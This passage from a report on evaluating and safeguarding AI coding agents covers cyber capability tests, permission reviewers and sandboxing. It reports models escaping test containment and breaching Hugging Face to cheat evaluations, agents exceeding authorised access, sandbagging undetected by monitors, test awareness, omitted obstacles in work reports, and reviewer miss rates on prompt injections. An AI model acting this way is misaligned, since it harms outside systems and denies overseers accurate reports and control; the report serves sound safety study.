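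The task was easier than a real attack because the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with good monitoring might notice an intruder within five hours, but the low cost would let an attacker try many companies.

### Scoring and comparison with people

Each Zero Energy run is scored on whether the model completes the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every run.

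Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the model's true success rate. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. A bigger uncertainty is how often the model would succeed on other networks, because all the runs used the same one.

The other scores rose more gradually. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the security version of the previous generation, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A complete attack can go from impossible to routine while the underlying skills improve by less, because every step has to work. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete an attack with ten independent steps about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it about 60% of the time. Tests of single skills can therefore give little warning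 of a sudden change in an agent's ability to complete whole tasks.

Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to measure models against human ability, and a human comparison would also make the Zero Energy result easier to interpret. If a good security tester could break into the same network in an afternoon, a model that does it for $50 of computing would mainly save money. If only a few experts in the world could do it, the model would give many people an ability they have never had. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how fast models are improving, but not which of these is the case.

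Tests on real software indirectly compare models with human experts. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, even though the browser's developers and outside researchers have searched its code for years. This is good evidence that the model can find flaws that skilled people have missed. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes similar results, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. Experts directed some of the work in these tests, which makes it harder to say what the model would have done alone.

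### The threshold and the safeguards it triggers

No single score makes a model Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. This standard puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, so a developer can add protection before an attack succeeds. It also leaves much to the company's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform the Critical rating from those that are only informational, but outsiders can't easily tell how much weight each test had.

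OpenAI restricted Astra well before its release because of the rating. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored every run in which the model used tools, with staff on call who could stop the work. Astra also had to pass behavioural tests before most employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet these rules.

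For the public release, OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour to all work in which Astra uses tools. At launch, the company also limited Astra to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits.

### Four questions about the same agent

A developer can't tell from a high capability score how a model behaves in ordinary use. Published evaluations of coding agents address four questions, each needing its own kind of test.

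| Question | Example of a test | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | Zero Energy | Completed attacks |
| What does it tend to do? | OpenAI's simulation of internal Codex tasks | Flags for misbehaviour |
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | RedCode and OpenAI's later tests of harmful actions | Refusals and other safe responses |
| Does the finished product resist attack? | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | New flaws that let an attacker cross a security boundary |

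A model's capability and its propensity to act unsafely can change in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found its new model better at discovering flaws but less inclined to leave a sandbox in controlled tests. A developer who measured only one of these would think the model had become only more dangerous or only safer.

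### What an agent tends to do

A propensity evaluation tests what a model or agent tends to do when left to choose. The measurements of overeager actions and cheating in the previous section are examples. In its largest test of this kind for Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

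Real tasks are a more realistic test than invented scenarios, but OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, and a flag isn't proof of harm. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If the flagging system relied on this text, part of the drop in flagged misbehaviour could come from Astra revealing less.

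Another of OpenAI's tests measures propensity under pressure, meaning whether the model keeps to the rules when breaking them might help it succeed. The test gives the model a difficult ExploitGym problem and a honeypot, a decoy that the model shouldn't exploit. Keeping to the rules matters more for a highly capable model because it has more ways to break them.

### Whether an agent refuses

RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether coding agents would run or write code known to be risky. It had more than 4,000 test cases and covered 19 language models. Rashidi reports that agents rejected dangerous operating system commands more often than code with subtle flaws. A dangerous command may be easier to recognize than flawed code, which can look like ordinary work.

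The models tested in RedCode are now far out of date. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader framework for testing how models handle harmful programming requests. For a current model, the closest equivalent is a set of tests in the Astra card that grade an agent's actions as well as its final answer. OpenAI based these tests on difficult examples from real use and found that Astra recognised and avoided harmful actions better than its predecessor.

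OpenAI also tests whether people can persuade Astra to answer requests it should refuse. One set of prompts covers cybersecurity, biology and violence. Half of them come from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes it harder for Astra to pass by having learned one attacker's patterns. In a second test, the attacker can adjust its approach over several messages, and Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. OpenAI runs both tests without the classifiers that also protect the released product.

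A higher refusal rate isn't always better. Security researchers need to study flaws and test exploits, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to help them more often (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). For a product with verified customers, a lower refusal rate may mean that it works as intended.

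Refusal can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how the new models respond to high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to talk out of refusing.

### Whether the product resists attack

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Its 2026 Berlin event had a category for coding agents for the first time, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets.

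To succeed in the contest, an entry had to exploit a flaw in the agent during normal use, through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository. The organisers ruled out attacks that only made the model say something it shouldn't, and contestants couldn't rely on modes that turn off permission checks. The contest therefore tested the whole product, including its harness and permission system.

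Researchers at a hacking contest demonstrated flaws in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. One contestant won $40,000 for breaking into Codex through a single flaw in how it handled input, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the companies already knew about.

A result like this proves that a flaw existed, but it can't show how often attackers would find one. Contestants choose their targets, so a product with no successful entries may have attracted less effort. The contest also leaves out attacks that mislead the model without exploiting a software flaw, so the prompt injection tests described earlier are still needed.

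### What can distort a score

The harness affects what a model can achieve. If it hides error messages or cuts off long outputs, the model may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. OpenAI used the same research harness to compare GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux flaws, and the newer model exploited more than five times as many. Using one harness makes the comparison fairer, although it may still suit one model better.

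Safeguards can lower a score too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command shell, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to attacks. Fable's score is more useful for choosing a product, while Mythos's is more useful for assessing what the model could do without safeguards.

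An evaluation can miss an ability completely if it allows too little time or money. With a four-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have completed none of its Zero Energy runs, since the fastest took more than five hours. An attacker may also be willing to spend far more than a tester. A model's failure on an evaluation is therefore good evidence of safety only if the tester tried at least as hard as a serious attacker would.

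Leaked answers inflate scores. A model may have seen a task's solution in its training data or may find it during the test, as Claude did when it searched a project's history and decrypted an answer key. Tests that use a network without a planted attack route, or that ask the model to find unknown flaws in real software, avoid part of this problem because they have no prepared solution to leak.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes propensity tests too optimistic. It could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could do so without being caught by its monitors. The monitors therefore can't rule out that Astra sandbags on its own, though the finding isn't evidence that it does.

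GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that future models will probably always suspect they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Anthropic has the same concern about its own models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

These problems make low scores harder to interpret than high ones. A model can't complete a complex attack by pretending, so Astra's results on Zero Energy show a real ability, even allowing for the head start. A low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tester gave it a poor harness or too little time, or that the model held back. Low scores therefore need the most checking, since they would be used to justify lighter safeguards.

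### When the test itself causes harm

A cyber evaluation gives a capable model an offensive task, often without safeguards. The model may have many hours to look for a way to succeed. If the boundary around the test fails, little else may stop the model from attacking a real system.

During internal cyber evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026, models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the aim as cheating on the test and says that no customer data was stolen.

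Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's tests had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and access to credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI says the agents did this because they were trying to complete the evaluations. Nobody had asked them to attack these systems, so this was an overeager action on a much larger scale than deleting a code branch.

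The Hugging Face breach involved two models. OpenAI had found one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, unable to complete attacks on hardened targets. The other, an unreleased research model, may have done the harder parts, and the systems they broke into may have been less well protected than the test targets. Even so, a rating below Critical did not rule out serious damage outside the test.

OpenAI responded with stricter network and access controls, more monitoring and regular security tests of its research systems. Researchers have also begun to test the evaluation environments. Rashidi's review includes SandboxEval, which checks whether an evaluation framework leaks data, allows unauthorised file changes or gives untrusted code network access. Such checks are useful because a boundary that is adequate for one generation of models may fail with the next.

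Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and reached other systems. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low because, it said, the recent disclosures about cyber evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

By mid-October, the incidents had reportedly led the European Commission to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). In early December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and therefore doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the law would apply to a model once it is on the market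 but might not cover earlier testing, when the model runs with the fewest safeguards.

### How results affect a release

A high capability score usually leads to more safeguards and only sometimes to a delay. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra in August after its cyber results. OpenAI released the model about four weeks later with the restrictions described above, although it had given Astra its highest cyber rating.

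In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor test results. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

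One practical reason to treat the two kinds of result differently is that a developer can restrict who uses a dangerous skill and block certain requests, but these measures do less to stop a model from deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions during ordinary work. The decision still depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

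Anthropic uses capability results to set different levels of access to the same model. It offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those areas can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The safeguards change what users can get the model to do, but not its underlying tendencies. When Anthropic released the first pair, in June 2026, it assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar.

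Less capable models get lighter safeguards. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and gave it safeguards similar to those on older Opus models. Lighter safeguards spare most users unnecessary refusals, but they make accurate capability tests more important, because if a test underestimated a model's abilities, the developer would release it with too few safeguards.

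OpenAI also limits access to its strongest cyber tools, but with a separately trained model, GPT-6 Cyber. Only approved customers can use it, initially a small group. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Approving customers reduces deliberate misuse, but it can't prevent an approved customer's agent from making a mistake or following a hostile instruction. Because these customers use the model to find and test real flaws, they also depend more than most on it staying within its limits.

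## Who approves an agent's actions

Before an agent's action runs, the harness can check it against fixed rules, ask the user to approve it, or send it to an automated reviewer. Claude Code and Codex use all three, but they use the automated reviewer at different points.

### Rules, users and automated reviewers

Fixed rules usually come first. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users and administrators of Claude Code can write rules that allow an action, block it or force a permission prompt. For example, a rule might let the agent run a project's tests without asking. Codex has similar rules that match the beginning of a command. A rule produces the same result every time, but it doesn't account for whether the user wanted the command or what it would do in a given project.

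When no rule applies, the harness can prompt the user for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it does so before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Codex prompts less often because its sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without approval, but needs it to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Users know what they meant by their request, but they may not understand the command they are asked to approve.

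An automated reviewer approves or denies actions in the user's place. Anthropic's version is the classifier in auto mode, which is now the starting mode in both VS Code and the terminal. OpenAI's is Auto-review, which its documentation describes as opt-in. Auto-review weighs the possible harm against the user's authorisation. It denies critical-risk actions and approves high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them.

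### What each reviewer checks and sees

Auto-review checks only actions that would otherwise pause for the user's approval, mainly requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox, so it also checks commands that would run directly on the developer's machine.

If an agent uses a shell command to delete a folder of old results inside the project, Codex runs the command without a review because its sandbox allows changes there. In Claude Code, the classifier checks the command first unless a rule already settles whether it can run. If the agent instead tries to upload the folder to an outside server, each product sends the action to its reviewer.

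| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only actions, most edits in the project folder, actions that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox and rules already allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Nearly everything else, with or without a sandbox | Requests that would otherwise pause for the user |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, instruction file, and tool calls other than read-only lookups | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
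| After repeated denials | Returns to permission prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |

The reviewers differ most in whether they see the results of tool calls. Anthropic hides these from its classifier so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. It also hides the agent's own messages, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. The drawback is that the classifier may not know whose job or file a command would delete. OpenAI's reviewer can see tool results and, on rare occasions, runs read-only checks of its own.

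After a single denial, both products tell the agent to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block. Users can also change what Claude Code's classifier allows by giving the agent instructions. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads to the shared project until the user lifts the restriction. Permission has to be more specific, so "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. A restriction given in conversation can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anything that must never happen.

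### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the proposed actions were dangerous, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

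Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. In Anthropic's figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. These figures are from before auto mode became the default, so fewer sessions may bypass the prompts now.

Many users also write allow-rules that are much broader than they look. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run whatever program the agent writes, so a rule that allows all Python commands allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen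 and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same kind of rule among "a sizable minority" of its own staff who use Codex.

Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode because they would let the most powerful commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and to extend the sandbox to other folders they regularly use. Both reduce approval requests without giving the agent a general exemption.

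### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each tester used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also measured whether auto mode would block the same commands.

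| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds very little protection on top of an automated reviewer.

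The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic designed the experiment and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers may read a command more carefully when it could erase their own company's database. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more alert, but they didn't know what it measured.

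The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for auto mode to recognise because, unlike real overeager actions, they had no connection to the user's task. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

The experiment is good evidence that people often miss dangerous commands among many routine prompts. It is much weaker evidence about how someone reviews one important change when they know what is at stake.

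### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

OpenAI's main argument for Auto-review is that it interrupts people far less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
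| Agent continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for only three. The sandbox prevented even more interruptions by letting 93% of the actions run without review. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings.

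The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were safe or the seven denials necessary. In a separate sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of every 720 requests that a person would allow, so a person might have allowed all seven of the requests it denied in the snapshot. Those denials wouldn't necessarily have been mistakes, because people sometimes approve dangerous actions.

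### Why the published catch rates don't give a ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures for the share of dangerous actions their reviewers catch:

| Catch rate | Reviewer | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|
| About 83% | Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's own use |
| 89% | Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands in the tester experiment |
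| 90.3% | Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions |
| 93% | Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into real coding sessions |
| 99.3% | Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections in three categories |

The highest and lowest figures are for different problems. A prompt injection may try to send a password to an unknown server, which is suspicious whatever the user asked for. To recognise an overeager action, the reviewer has to work out how far the user's permission extends. In the evaluation that produced the 83% figure, Anthropic's classifier also did better on obvious threats, catching 94.3% of synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

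The catch rate also depends on which categories are counted. OpenAI's 99.3% covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside services. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer, so the rate also depends partly on who labels an action as dangerous.

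The 93% figure covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had kept secret. Anthropic used the shared attacks to improve the classifier, so they are an easier test. But the new version also did better on the secret attacks, catching about half of those the old one had missed and missing about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating the remaining 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

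The 83% figure is the only one in the table based on real mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. Anthropic measured the 83% on a March 2026 version that used an older model.

A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocks everything catches every dangerous action. The quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier caught about 93% of the 52 overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage flags. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but the catch rate fell to 83%.

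### When the request doesn't state the limits

Independent testing on deliberately ambiguous requests found a much lower catch rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for operations work, such as restarting services and deleting old files. In these tests, 81% of out-of-scope actions went ahead, partly because the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between this and Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different kind of work tested.

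Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of three products in November, using the same requests. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's rate comes from only 24 actions, compared with 84 for Codex.

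In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. A careful human reviewer who saw only the request and those results might have approved many of them too.

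Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. On the same actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. Using a stronger model without the added sentence didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer, Codex missed 82 of the 84 actions, and with the smaller default model it missed 77.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key. Real users may forget a limit or describe it badly, so they should expect a smaller benefit.

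The study also shows that reviewers miss more out-of-scope actions when tool results are hidden, as Anthropic hides them. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers that knew the limits but couldn't see tool results missed 9% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 2% when they could also see the results. The improvement was largest for commands that identified a job only by its number, since the owner's name appeared in an earlier result. But the study didn't put hostile text into what the reviewers read, so it didn't test the danger that Anthropic hides the results to avoid.

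### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". OpenAI's own testers found that it wrongly approved some commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

The developer Simon Willison, writing independently of both companies, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He also wants evidence on prompt injection that is more independent than the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

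Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use. It also says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. An 11% miss rate may be acceptable when the worst result is an hour of lost work that version control can restore, but it is much harder to accept when a command could erase the only copy of a customer database.

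People can also know things that an automated reviewer doesn't. The person responsible for a database may know that last night's backup failed or that another team is using the system. They also know what they meant by the request, which is the information that was missing in most of the errors Yang and colleagues found. To use this knowledge, they need time to read the proposed change, and an automated reviewer can free up that time by handling routine requests.

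The Claude Code team takes a similar approach to reviewing finished code. It aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). A team can track both figures to check whether it has removed too much human review, although they may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster until one happens.

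Claude Code users can write a rule that forces a permission prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks production deployments and merges of pull requests that no person has approved, unless the user specifically authorises them. In Codex, a team can keep sending approval requests to the user for sensitive work, and administrators can restrict Auto-review.

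## Agents running on the developer's own machine

When a reviewer approves the wrong command, the damage depends on what that command can reach. On a developer's own machine, without any further boundary, it can reach almost everything the developer can:

- **Personal files.** The agent can read and change private documents and other projects as well as the one it is working on.
- **Saved credentials.** Developers often keep cloud keys in files in their home folder and access tokens in environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start.
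- **The internal network.** A laptop may have access to company servers that outsiders can't contact. It may also run services, such as debuggers, that obey any program on the same machine without asking for a password.
- **Logged-in sessions.** Command-line tools for GitHub and cloud services stay logged in, so an agent can use them without knowing the password. If the user lets the agent control the screen, it works on the real desktop, where the browser may be logged in to other sites.

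Many developers seem to run agents without isolation. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% currently ran them in an isolated environment. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects the share among all developers to be much lower. However, the survey may have missed some sandbox use, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used isolation explained that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough.

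### Operating-system sandboxes

A simple way to restrict an agent is to list the commands it must not run. Such lists are unreliable because many different commands can have the same effect. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 of these lists from GitHub, in which 69.0–98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

An operating-system sandbox restricts the running process instead, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox, and any program the command starts has the same limits. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which controls the files and network connections a command can use. Codex adds seccomp, which filters programs' requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The seccomp filter is optional in Claude Code.

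The defaults differ between the two products, as OpenAI and Anthropic describe them:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off | No domains allowed at first; a new one needs approval |
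| Protected from writing | The .git, .agents and .codex folders | Most Claude Code settings, shell startup files, and parts of .git |
| Native Windows | Has its own sandbox | Commands run without a sandbox |

The protected folders hold settings and scripts that other programs load later. If a sandboxed command could edit them, it could cause code to run outside the sandbox in the next session. In Codex, the protection also prevents an agent inside the sandbox from saving a commit, because a commit writes to .git.

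A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's login keys, while one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network. The post also reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

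The main drawback of these sandboxes is that some tools stop working. In Claude Code, Docker commands fail, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved server, because they don't use the sandbox's network filter. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic warns that exempting a script in the project folder is especially risky, because the agent can edit the script.

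Claude Code's sandbox also leaves several gaps by default:

- Commands can read nearly every file on the computer, including files that contain credentials.
- The agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) operate outside the sandbox.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it.

Users can close each of these gaps. They can block commands from reading particular files, or replace a credential with a placeholder, which the network filter swaps for the real value only in requests to approved servers. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes similar rules for Codex, still in beta, that can hide files containing secrets inside a project the agent can otherwise edit. Users can also set Claude Code not to start without a working sandbox. To cover the file tools, MCP servers and hooks, a user has to run the whole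 agent in an isolated environment. Anthropic offers a separate package that does this with the same operating-system features, but it is a research preview.

### Development containers

If the whole agent runs inside a development container, its file tools, MCP servers and hooks can't reach the developer's other files unless someone has shared them with the container. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as medium, since the user needs Docker and has to configure the container for the project. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example containers with a firewall that limits outgoing connections.

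An agent in a container can still change the project, and it can leak anything in the container if the network rules allow it. OpenAI warns that this includes the user's Codex credentials, and advises developers to turn off Codex's own sandbox inside a container only if they trust the project.

A container also shares a kernel with the computer it runs on, so a flaw in the container software can expose that computer. Rashidi gives the example of Leaky Vessels, a now-fixed flaw in the widely used program runc that let a malicious container reach the host's files. Misconfiguration is another danger. In SandboxEscapeBench, which Rashidi also reviews, researchers deliberately weakened containers in known ways, and capable models could find and exploit the weaknesses.

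### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent would have to break through the virtualisation software to reach the rest of the laptop. Prasakis considers this isolation stronger than a container's but leaves open how it compares with Seatbelt, which the macOS kernel enforces.

SideKernel, which Prasakis described in October 2026, runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a microVM, a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. It shares only the current folder with the agent. A small program outside the virtual machine adds the user's login credentials to Claude's requests, so after the first login the agent never holds them.

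Prasakis tested SideKernel's features but not its speed or memory use. Capsem, another local virtual-machine sandbox, takes about 580 milliseconds from starting the machine to having a working shell, according to its own *Performance Results*. A developer would hardly notice this delay once per session, but it would add up if the harness started a new machine for every command.

Starting the machine is only part of the delay, because the code also needs its packages and data. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared small snapshots that already contained them. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing code sandboxes, and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, so start-up must have taken up a large share of the time in those systems. But the tests used individual scripts, and start-up time would matter less in a long coding session on a machine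 that stays on.

Inconvenience seems to bother sandbox users more than slowness does. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking, seven found it hard or slow to share files, and four complained that the sandbox was slow.

SideKernel makes these tasks easier by restoring some of the agent's access. It automatically connects network services inside the virtual machine to the laptop, although Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. The agent can also read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Because it runs Linux, developers can't use it to test native Mac applications.

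### Allowing a domain allows everything it offers

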